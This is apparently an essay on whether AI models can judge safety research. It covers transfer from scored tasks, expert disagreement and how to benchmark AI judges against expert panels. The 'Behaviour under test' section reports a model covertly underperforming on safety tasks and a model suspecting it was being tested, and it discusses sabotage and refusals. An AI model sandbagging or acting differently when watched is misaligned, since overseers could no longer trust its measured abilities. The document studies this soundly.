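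Both models lost roughly half of their efficiency or more, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5, the newer model, kept its lead, which suggests that progress on scored tasks carries over to some extent to tasks where the score is hidden. It also found a sensible substitute for the missing score, often building its own test from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden data to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. However, these tasks still had a definite score that a good guess could come close to, and an open safety question may not have one.

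Training experiments can show more about cause and effect. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) rewarded one copy of a small language model for correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained another copy on open-ended conversation, with rewards from a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. The two copies scored almost the same on a standard mathematics test, at 79.8% and 79.2%. On a test of open-ended conversation, the original model scored 4.3%, the copy trained on mathematics 29.9%, and the copy trained on conversation 61.2%.

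Mathematics therefore produced a little under half of the gain in conversation. More checkable questions did not seem to help, since another model trained on 46 times as many, from a wider range of subjects, scored 30.3%. These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Some skill carried over, but the rest of the gain required rewards based on human approval. Such rewards work for conversation because people can usually tell a helpful reply from a poor one, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they would work for the hardest judgments in safety research. The models were also small, and an AI judge scored the conversations.

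The most encouraging evidence comes from judging research ideas. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI judges scored 72 AI-generated ideas from 12 fields. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Stronger models agreed more with the experts, so general progress seems to bring models closer to expert opinion. But the ideas came from six systems, which may have made good and bad ones easier to tell apart than in TASTE. GPT-6 Astra also agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on soundness, the dimension closest to whether an idea would work.

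Even within research judgment, skill at one task, such as proposing experiments, may not carry over to another, such as ranking them. Kanke asked agents to propose small experiments based on recent papers and to rank their own proposals. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' top-ranked experiments were the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the ones the agents had written down first.

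### What a few models can show

Model rankings on TASTE and the Conceptual Reasoning Index are weak evidence about whether the two tests measure one general skill. Fable 5 scored highest on TASTE and Opus 5 scored highest on the index, which may suggest that the tests measure different skills. But the two models differ on TASTE by about eight of the 92 pairs, which could easily be chance. Fable 5 also refused to answer some of the index's questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers in their place, so the two models' index scores are not fully independent.

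The effect of extra reasoning is just as hard to interpret. If the reasoning that models learn from mathematics and code were useful everywhere, more of it should improve every kind of judgment. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5 on TASTE. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models from 2025 with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced errors in judging critiques in six pairs, increased them in three and made no difference in one, but most of the changes were small compared with the uncertainty. Opus 5 chose machine-learning experiments better when Jaffe and Sherburn let it reason for longer, but on TASTE longer reasoning did not help it in both formats. TASTE has so few pairs that it could have missed a real benefit.

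A correlation across many models would be better evidence than the ranking of two models, but the existing samples are too small. The published averages for the seven agents that Geng and colleagues tested give a correlation of 0.64 between predictive accuracy and insight. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.94, so the true correlation could be anything from slightly negative to nearly perfect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 unrelated models with accurate scores on both tests. TASTE could not supply those scores, because its 19 results vary about as much as guesses would, and even a perfect measure of the same skill would hardly correlate with them.

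A strong correlation between two tests could also mislead, because companies improve their models at many things at once. Newer models may do better on both tests even if training for one doesn't improve performance on the other. Researchers can rule this out by changing one part of the training and keeping everything else fixed, as Yin and colleagues did.

### Behaviour under test

A test score is a guide to a model's work only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a new model very often suspected it was being tested.

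These habits could distort a score in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test may take more care than it would at work, making its judgment look better than it is. A model with doubts about a safety project may put in less effort, which an examiner could mistake for poor judgment. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave sabotage out of their argument, so hidden underperformance would add to the problem they describe.

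Open refusals are easier to deal with, because researchers at least know that they need someone else for the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Refusals can still complicate a comparison. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn set, so they had to check that its lead held on the other seven.

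An examiner can look for hidden differences in a model's effort without knowing the right answers, by presenting the same technical choice once in a safety project and once in an ordinary engineering project. If the model's answers differ, its score reflects willingness as well as skill. Placing such choices among the model's everyday tasks would also make the test harder to recognise.

### Starting with research that people can check

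Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, agrees that evaluation is a central obstacle but thinks developers can work around it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he proposes that developers first automate the safety research they can check by experiment or formal proof. They would then use this automated labour to improve how they evaluate the rest, including what he calls conceptual research. His examples include studying how training generalises and how to detect scheming.

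The agents that Chen and colleagues tested beat human ideas wherever a benchmark supplied the score, which supports the first step. The second step still depends on transfer, because researchers can validate a new evaluation method only on cases whose answers they know. But they would be trusting a method whose failures they could study in thousands of cheap experiments, which seems better than trusting a model's taste directly.

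Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with such methods. Many of the methods break a hard judgment into easier parts, but experts may still dispute some of those parts. Someone must also combine the parts, which brings back the problem of the ten papers. Time could also be short, because research into making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than safety research, as Carlsmith accepts.

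The sceptics still propose some tests, including one that uses questions only specialists can check. The specialists provide the answers, and researchers then see whether AI help leads non-specialists to the truth or just persuades them. The mistaken critique that fooled Opus 4 would be a good item, because it sounds right to someone who has not thought carefully about which premise contains the moral claim.

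They also propose using finished research that the model has never seen. An examiner would give an agent the notes, code and early results of a completed project, ask it to continue, and compare its decisions with people's decisions. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) describes a small trial of a similar idea with four recent safety papers. Seven models saw each paper's main finding, but not its follow-up experiments, and proposed up to 64 experiments. An AI judge then checked which of the hidden experiments they had guessed.

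Together the models guessed all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Fable 5, the best model on TASTE, did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers, and the gap between them was always within the margin of error. Some other models differed by more. A reader criticised the small sample and noticed that a check for memorisation had flagged a model released before the paper it had supposedly memorised. Both sides later agreed that memorisation probably did not affect the results.

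A more basic weakness is that the examiner counts only the experiments the human researchers ran, although others might have been as good or better. *IdeaTaste* addresses this with a blind review, in which experts compared AI proposals with papers that research communities went on to publish in 2026. The experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper, so those were apparently weak ideas, not opportunities that people had missed. But the review again relied on expert opinion, so it could miss a good idea that the whole field undervalues.

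### A result that would settle it

An experiment could settle much of the dispute over transfer by using questions on which the answers people approve are often wrong. Researchers would collect several hundred questions that specialists can answer reliably but that mislead other people. They would then train many versions of one model on different sets of checkable tasks that exclude these questions. Before testing each version on the misleading questions, they would predict its score from its results on the checkable tasks. They would also record how often non-specialist reviewers accepted its wrong answers.

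The case for transfer would be much stronger if the predictions held across subjects and training methods and the remaining mistakes did not become more convincing. The sceptics' case would be stronger if versions with equal scores on checkable tasks differed widely on the misleading questions, or if reviewers accepted a growing share of the remaining mistakes as training continued.

Even a good result would come from questions that some people can answer. Researchers could partly address this by repeating the experiment with reviewers ranging from beginners to near-specialists. If the predictions were as accurate on questions that only the best specialists could judge as on easier ones, that would be some reason to expect them to stay accurate slightly beyond human ability. If accuracy fell as questions got harder for people to judge, a developer would have little reason to rely on the predictions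 for open safety questions.

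## Whether expert disagreement is error or a difference in values and assumptions

Two experts may disagree about a proposal because one of them has made a mistake, or because they want different things from research. The right way to test an AI depends on which it is. Suppose four experts compare many pairs of proposals, and two experts agree on 65% of pairs on average. Two very different groups could produce that number:

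| | One shared standard | Two schools of two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a school | 65% | 85% |
| Agreement between schools | no separate schools | 55% |
| Average over all six pairings of experts | 65% | 65% |

When experts share one standard, they disagree because they sometimes misjudge the work. Averaging more experts cancels out these errors and gives a better label. When experts belong to two schools with different standards, the average is a compromise that nobody holds, and it shifts with the number of people invited from each school. If the schools were equally represented, a model that agreed with one 85% of the time and with the other 55% would score 70% overall. Reporting the two scores separately would be more useful, because 70% doesn't describe the model's agreement with either school.

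Differences in assumptions fall between error and differences in values. If one researcher expects a technique to work on future models and another doesn't, at most one of them is right, but we may not know which. Averaging their probabilities still makes sense, since average forecasts tend to be accurate. Averaging their ratings of a project based on the technique is riskier, because a project that one expert considers excellent and another worthless gets the same middling score as one that both consider mediocre.

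### Three sources of variation

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate three sources of variation in judges' decisions. Some judges are generally more severe than others. Judges also have stable personal patterns, so one may be lenient overall but consistently hard on shoplifters. And the same judge may treat the same case differently from day to day, perhaps because of mood or the previous case.

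Researchers can distinguish error from a difference in values and assumptions by having the same experts rate the same work more than once. In an invented example, Ana and Ben score three proposals in March and again in June.

| Proposal | Ana, March | Ana, June | Ben, March | Ben, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Ana's scores average 6 and Ben's average 4, so Ana is two points more generous. After correcting for that, Ana's average for A is still four points above Ben's, and her average for B is four points below his. Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B in both months, which suggests a stable difference. Every score moved by two points between March and June, which is day-to-day variation. A real study would need many more ratings, because an average of two ratings still includes some of this variation.

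The March scores alone could not have shown whether Ana would keep liking A. The NeurIPS variance model has the same limitation, since its "personal opinion" mixes stable views with passing ones.

Differences in how severely experts rate don't matter if a test uses only the order in which each expert ranks the proposals, and averaging several ratings of the same work by the same person reduces day-to-day variation. Repeated ratings don't remove a stable personal pattern in how an expert ranks proposals. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count this pattern as error too, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is available. In research, the pattern may reflect a defensible view of what matters, or it may be a mistake that the expert makes every time.

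### How steady one expert is

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. Typically about three weeks later, the researchers scored another set, which again included the idea from the paper. Nobody had told them an idea would be repeated.

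The intraclass correlation between the two scores researchers gave the repeated idea was 0.586, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76. About 41% of the variance therefore came from researchers disagreeing with their own earlier scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a researcher this consistent would make the same choice about 70% of the time when comparing the same two ideas twice. The true figure is probably lower, because how harshly a researcher scores overall counts as consistency here but does not help them choose between ideas.

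Reliability between reviewers at NeurIPS was about 0.3. If the same were true of the Duke researchers, roughly 30% of the variance in their judgments would be shared between experts, 30% would be particular to one expert but stable, and 40% would change from one occasion to the next. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups judged different kinds of work, but it suggests that more than half of the apparent disagreement between experts could be each expert's own inconsistency.

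The evidence for a general drift in standards is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues had also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of scores and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, which would have looked like a success for the tuning if the repeated idea's score had not risen by more. After adjusting for that rise, the change was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is still possible.

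The weights the group gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change detectably between rounds, so people's priorities may be steadier than their scores.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) also found in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that experts often changed their scores when they rescored business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. All the percentages they report for this check are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

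### The reasons researchers give

Recorded discussions can show why raters' scores differ. Baig and colleagues transcribed the conversations between the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE. Claude Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements and assigned each a main reason.

| Main reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
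| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| They had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They judged or weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The first four reasons make up 37%, and clearer proposals or more reading time would probably remove many of these disagreements. Different expectations and different weightings make up 44%, and more careful reading would not settle those. With only 129 disagreements, the gap between 37% and 44% could easily be due to chance.

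Even the 44% includes factual disagreements. The 23% who differed in their expectations disagreed about facts, some of which an experiment could establish. The 21% includes disputes about how novel or tractable a proposal was, which are also partly factual. Differences in values alone may therefore explain only a small share of the disagreements in TASTE.

One disagreement shows how hard it can be to separate error from a difference in values. A researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They understood each other but kept their rankings. Baig and colleagues present this as a conflict between tractability and novelty, but the first researcher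 also said she had not seen relevant papers, so unequal knowledge may have contributed.

The breakdown also leaves out day-to-day variation. A researcher who gave a low score because she was tired will still offer a reason when a colleague asks for one. Some of the 44% may therefore be passing opinions that people defended once they had to explain them.

After the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had missed an incorrect proof or closely related work. The responses may understate how often committees made mistakes,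 because people are slow to abandon a decision and the most diligent chairs may have been most likely to respond.

### Weighing the same criteria differently

Reviewers can agree on a paper's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about whether to accept it. Carole Lee described this in 2015 as commensuration bias, in which reviewers weight criteria such as novelty and soundness differently, even under identical instructions.

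The organisers of the 2013 AAAI conference tried to make reviewers weigh criteria in the same way. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) reports that the organisers wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe ones. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on some criterion and did not score 1 on any. Many reviewers ignored this rule. Followed literally, it would strongly favour a beautifully written paper that was below average in every other way.

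Noothigattu and colleagues instead used 9,197 reviews from another AI conference, IJCAI 2017, to learn a common rule for turning criterion scores into an overall recommendation. They assumed only that a higher score on a criterion should never lower the recommendation. Among all such rules, they chose the one whose recommendations had the smallest total absolute difference from the reviewers' actual ones. They then replaced each recommendation with the one the rule gave for that reviewer's criterion scores. The resulting programme shared 79.2% of its papers with the real one.

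Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used a simplified model to estimate that a common rule would change nearly 16% of decisions at ICLR 2026. Contribution influenced overall scores there far more than soundness or presentation did.

These figures probably overstate differences in values. A reviewer may depart from the common rule because of an off day or a quality the form does not ask about. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) compared one rule for all evaluators with a separate rule for each type. The average errors on the data used for fitting were almost the same, 0.456 and 0.465, so the types seem to weigh criteria similarly, though individuals within a type could still differ.

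A common rule can also erase a minority view. If all the reviewers agree on the criterion scores, the rule that Noothigattu and colleagues use gives each paper the median recommendation. If three reviewers put novelty first and two put rigour first, the median can follow the novelty group on every paper. In a related criticism, *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) finds a trade-off between some of the fairness properties that motivated the method and its ability to capture what most reviewers agree on.

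Co-authors are a useful comparison because they rarely misread their own papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who had submitted several papers to NeurIPS 2021 to rank those papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about the order of their joint papers about a third of the time. This is somewhat less than the 40% expected between two reviewers of random submissions, even though papers by the same people may be closer in quality and so harder to rank. Knowing the work thoroughly apparently reduces disagreement but leaves a lot of it. Differences in values could explain what remains, and so could each co-author's pride in the paper they worked on most.

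If experts have different standards, a tester might ask them to write those standards down, then give the model what they wrote. Lin and colleagues tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. They adjusted a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) to imitate each expert, using the expert's professional background and a few scored examples. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for one.

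One explanation is that much of an expert's judgment is tacit. The experts also described their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. A stronger model might use the descriptions better, but Baig and colleagues had mixed results with much newer models. Examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5 on TASTE. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

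### Testing for one shared standard

Researchers can use cultural consensus theory to check whether a group has one standard or several. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder developed it in 1986 to study shared beliefs when the researcher does not know the "right" answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the task to working out the answer key to an exam while grading the people who took it.

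For choices between two proposals, the analyst first works out kappa for each pair of experts, which is 0.3 if they agree 65% of the time. If there is one standard and the experts make independent errors, the kappa for two experts should equal the product of their competences:

kappa for i and j = competence of i × competence of j

Competence means how closely someone follows the group's standard. The kappa between two experts should equal the product of their competences, so experts with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should have a kappa of 0.4. The analyst looks for one set of competences that reproduces the whole table of kappas, then uses eigenvalues to measure how much structure is left over. The first eigenvalue measures the strength of the main pattern in the table, and the second measures the strength of the next. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) explains that the main pattern gives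 the competences, which then serve as weights in calculating the consensus answers.

In the opening example, the first two eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0 for the four experts who share one standard, and 1.6 and 1.2 for the two schools. Average agreement is the same in both groups, but the large second eigenvalue in the second group reflects the split between the schools. A common rule of thumb is to assume one standard only if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. For the two schools, the ratio is only 1.3.

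A low ratio does not prove that there are several standards. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 10.26 and 6.73 for judgments of skin lesions, but only 2.76 and 2.62 for two groups answering questions about US state capitals and 2.81 for a trivia test. The capitals and trivia questions have correct answers, so ignorance and popular misconceptions can look like a difference in standards. A high ratio shows only that people share a standard, which could be mistaken.

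TASTE has too little data for this test. Two of its raters shared only six questions on average, or 18 comparisons between proposals, so their agreement rate would have a margin of error of at least 23 percentage points. A few experts who all rate the same hundred proposals would be more informative than many who each rate a few.

### Are there schools of thought in AI safety?

Surveys suggest that AI experts fall into clusters of belief, but most surveys are too small or too broad to map them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and described two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks catastrophic risks are overstated. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive for self-preservation.

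Field inferred the clusters from correlations between answers, but the same correlations could arise if people were spread evenly between two extremes. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety concepts, so unequal knowledge may explain part of the divide, although worry may also lead people to read more about the risks. Safety researchers, who made up 9.3% of respondents, mostly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. A panel drawn only from safety researchers could therefore show a consensus on risk that the wider field does not share.

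AI safety may have further divisions within it. In a discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the organiser reported a wide range of views. A commenter distinguished the circle around Constellation, a research centre, from others, including one around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of TASTE's ten researchers came from Constellation, so TASTE may understate how much the field disagrees about values.

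CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports a poll of 14 researchers and a larger online group. The larger group split over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Some of the split came from the wording, since people who agreed tended to mean neglected relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed tended to mean relative to common opinion. The 14 researchers also disagreed sharply about whether preventing extreme future suffering deserved priority over preventing human extinction. That disagreement is closer to a true conflict of values. However, CaML thinks its panel was more interested in suffering and animals than most alignment researchers are.

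O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to separating the parts of a judgment by asking 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research for importance and, separately, for the progress that $10 million could buy in two years. Eight areas rated highly for importance but not for progress, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. Many areas had only three or four raters, too few to reveal schools of thought. Both questions were about facts, since the survey defined importance as how much solving the problem would reduce severe harm, and neither covered which harms the experts cared about most.

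### How to settle it for a given set of questions

For a particular set of proposals, a tester could find out how much of the disagreement is error. The experts would rate some proposals again after several weeks, without knowing in advance which ones would return. These repeat ratings would measure how much each expert's scores vary from day to day. The experts would then discuss their remaining differences, as the LMCA raters did when they came to agree on nearly every critique. A few weeks later, the experts would rate the proposals once more in private. If their scores diverged again, the earlier agreement probably came from politeness or social pressure.

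To separate assumptions from values, the tester would ask about forecasts and priorities separately. In another invented example, Ana and Ben estimate each project's chance of success and say how much a success would be worth to them. Multiplying the two gives each project's expected value.

| | Project A | Project B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | A |
| Ben | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | B |
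| Ana's forecasts with Ben's values | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | A |
| Ben's forecasts with Ana's values | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 | B |

Ana and Ben have different forecasts and different values, but their preferences differ because of their forecasts. They disagree about whether project B will work, so the tester can average their probabilities or wait for evidence. If their preferences differed because of their values, no experiment on project B would resolve the disagreement, and the tester should keep a separate label for each view and score the AI on how well it predicts each one.

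The method works only if experts can say what they value, and results from Lin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they can. A tester can check this by using each expert's stated forecasts and values to predict that expert's choices between new projects. If the predictions fail, the stated values are a poor basis for separate labels, and the tester would do better to group experts by their choices.

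## What it takes to say that an AI matches or exceeds experts

Even when experts share one standard, a tester has to decide what score a model needs to match them. A common rule is that a model matches experts if it agrees with them as closely as they agree with one another. Applied correctly, this rule can show that a model predicts what experts think as well as one expert does, but not that it is as good as a panel. A model can also pass by repeating the experts' mistakes.

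### The ceiling on agreement with one expert

Suppose, much as in the model of the NeurIPS scores, that each expert's rating is the sum of two parts:

rating = shared component + private opinion

The shared component is what the experts have in common, and private opinion is the rest. Call their variances S and P. Assume that private opinions are unrelated to the shared component and to one another, and that P is the same for every expert. Two experts' ratings then vary together only through the shared component, and their correlation is

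r = S / (S + P)

One expert's ratings also vary together with the shared component by the amount S. But the shared component has a variance of only S, instead of S + P, so this correlation is higher:

S / √(S × (S + P)) = √r

If S is 2 and P is 3, two experts correlate at 0.4. A perfect judge of the shared component would correlate with one expert at √0.4, or about 0.63. To do better, the judge would have to predict that expert's private opinions.

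The same relation gives a real model's skill. If the model correlates with one expert at m, it correlates with the shared component at m / √r. This assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the opinions particular to each expert, which would be false for a model trained on one of those experts' judgments. The model and the experts must also rate the same pool of work. If the experts belong to two schools, the result describes only what the schools have in common.

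Averaging k experts leaves S unchanged and reduces the private variance to P / k. The panel's reliability is then the Spearman–Brown formula, written with variances:

R = S / (S + P / k)

The panel's average correlates with the shared component at √R.

### GPT-6 Astra and three experts

The three experts in *InsightPro* correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra correlated with them at 0.59. The highest correlation a model could reach with the experts is √0.57, or about 0.75. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the component the experts share is 0.59 / √0.57, or about 0.78.

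| Judge | Correlation with the shared component | Correlation with one new expert |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Average of three experts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Perfect judge of the shared component | 1.00 | 0.75 |

On these figures, GPT-6 Astra tracks the experts' consensus about as well as one expert does, and clearly less well than three together. This assumes that 0.59 is the model's average correlation with individual experts. If it is instead the correlation with the average of all three, the model's correlation with the shared component is 0.59 / 0.89, or 0.66, which is lower than one expert's.

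The sample is also too small to rank the model against one expert. With 72 ideas, a single correlation near 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.08, and averaging over pairs of experts and six rating dimensions removes only part of that error. The model would score higher than an expert on the shared component if the experts' true correlation were 0.49 (0.84 against 0.70), but lower if it were 0.65 (0.73 against 0.81).

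The shared component may also reflect things other than quality, such as detail. In a separate experiment, the *InsightPro* team expanded short descriptions of ideas into longer plans without changing the core ideas. For one set of ideas, two AI judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while their contribution scores hardly changed. The 72 ideas the experts rated came from six systems and kept their original formats. If experts also reward detail, GPT-6 Astra may have agreed with them partly because both preferred fuller descriptions.

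Even a perfect measure of consensus would leave open who is right. Suppose the consensus correlates with the truth at 0.5. A model that correlates with the consensus at 0.78 could then correlate with the truth at anything within

0.78 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.78²) × (1 − 0.5²))

or from −0.15 to 0.93. For one expert the range is −0.19 to 0.95, so equal skill at tracking the consensus says very little about which of them is closer to the truth. A judge who always knew the truth could even look incompetent. If the experts' private opinions contained no truth, that judge would correlate with each expert at 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.38, well below the 0.57 between experts.

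### How pooled labels flatter a model

Testers often compare a model with the average or median of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's. If they use the agreement between individuals as the human baseline, the model has an unfair advantage. In *InsightPro*, the experts correlate with one another at 0.57. A model exactly as good as one expert would correlate with the three-expert average at 0.67, so it would seem to beat the experts.

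A fairer baseline correlates each expert's ratings with the average of the other two experts' ratings, which gives 0.64. Including the expert's own ratings in the average would raise the correlation to 0.84, but would favour the humans instead.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in three published tests of AI judges for software engineering. People had rated summaries of code, the readability of code, and how well commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, explain the reason for a change. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

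| Items and judge | Judge with the median rating | People with one another | One person with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 pieces of code, Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 400 commit messages, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The 200 most disputed of those messages, GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The judge beats people in every row under the usual comparison. It falls behind the fairer baseline in the first two rows, and its lead on the disputed messages shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06. None of the three differences from the fairer baseline is statistically significant.

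Selecting disputed items creates a further bias. People whose disagreements determined the selection will necessarily agree poorly on those items, and a judge whose ratings played no part in it doesn't have this handicap. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 even against the held-out baseline. He et al. then put a human rater in the model's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same set-up.

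Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. These scores provide little evidence about research judgment, because rating short pieces of code is very different from judging research and the readability raters were students. The two biases, however, can affect any test that pools ratings or singles out disputed items.

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, where 0 means random scoring and 1 means agreeing with people as closely as they agree with one another. An item counts for more when people agree on it much more closely than a random scorer would agree with them. Suppose three people give an item 5 out of 5. A scorer who picks each number equally often is wrong by two points on average. A judge who gives it a 4 is wrong by one point, which is halfway between random scoring and the people's perfect agreement.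 If the three people give 1, 3 and 5, the item doesn't count. A model therefore gains nothing from luck on disputed items, but the score can't show whether it judges those items well. A score above 1 doesn't establish better judgment either, because a judge whose scores have little noise can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another.

### Permission to replace a rater

In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror turned the held-out comparison into a formal procedure called the alternative annotator test. It requires at least three human raters and is meant to show whether a model can replace them.

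1. The tester sets one rater aside.
2. For each item, the tester checks whether the model or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. The tester calculates how often each did at least as well as the other, then tests whether the model's share is higher than the rater's share minus a chosen margin.
4. The tester repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

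The margin allows for the higher cost of human ratings, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts. Suppose the model comes closer to the other experts' ratings on 30% of items, the expert comes closer on 40%, and they tie on the rest. The model then did at least as well as the expert on 60% of items, and the expert did at least as well as the model on 70%. With 300 items and similar results for every expert, the model would pass even though it is worse than each of them. A pass therefore means the model is an acceptable substitute given its price. With a margin of zero, the model would have to be significantly better than an expert at matching the others.

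Agreement percentages need a human baseline too. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) searched for coherent research ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to propose, and their AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. If these were choices between two ideas, and two experts would agree on 60% of them, then 68% is almost the highest score that a perfect judge of the shared component could reach. If two experts would agree on 75%, the AI judge agrees with an expert less often than another expert would.

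### AI reviews against paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim that AI outperforms experts at evaluating research. The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read academics' drafts and suggest improvements before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

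Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript twice, first with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and then with web search and a prompt designed for it. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the human and AI reviews. Three former editors of leading journals also each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them.

King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area, including methods and framing. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher every time and the editors did so in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also had about a third the rate of incorrect claims and cited no invented sources.

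GPT-5.5 might prefer the AI reviews because another AI wrote them. This is less likely because the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington rewrote the human ones in the AI's style. GPT-5.5 also made its overall rankings without seeing the manuscripts, but when it could read them, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

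The editors' verdict is more persuasive, but it is based on only ten pairs of reviews. If the editors tended to agree about each pair, the standard error of their 87% is closer to 11 percentage points than to 6. Even then, chance can't easily explain so large a lead.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on several objections from other researchers. Nearly all the papers were quantitative. A language model produced the criteria for comparing reviews, and nobody checked them against criteria that people chose. The editors also may not have known the papers' subjects well. This objection is the most serious, because a fluent review can impress someone who can't tell which comments matter. The lower rate of incorrect claims weakens this objection, although a comment can be correct and still trivial. Erz himself considers language models excellent reviewers and uses them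 on his own drafts.

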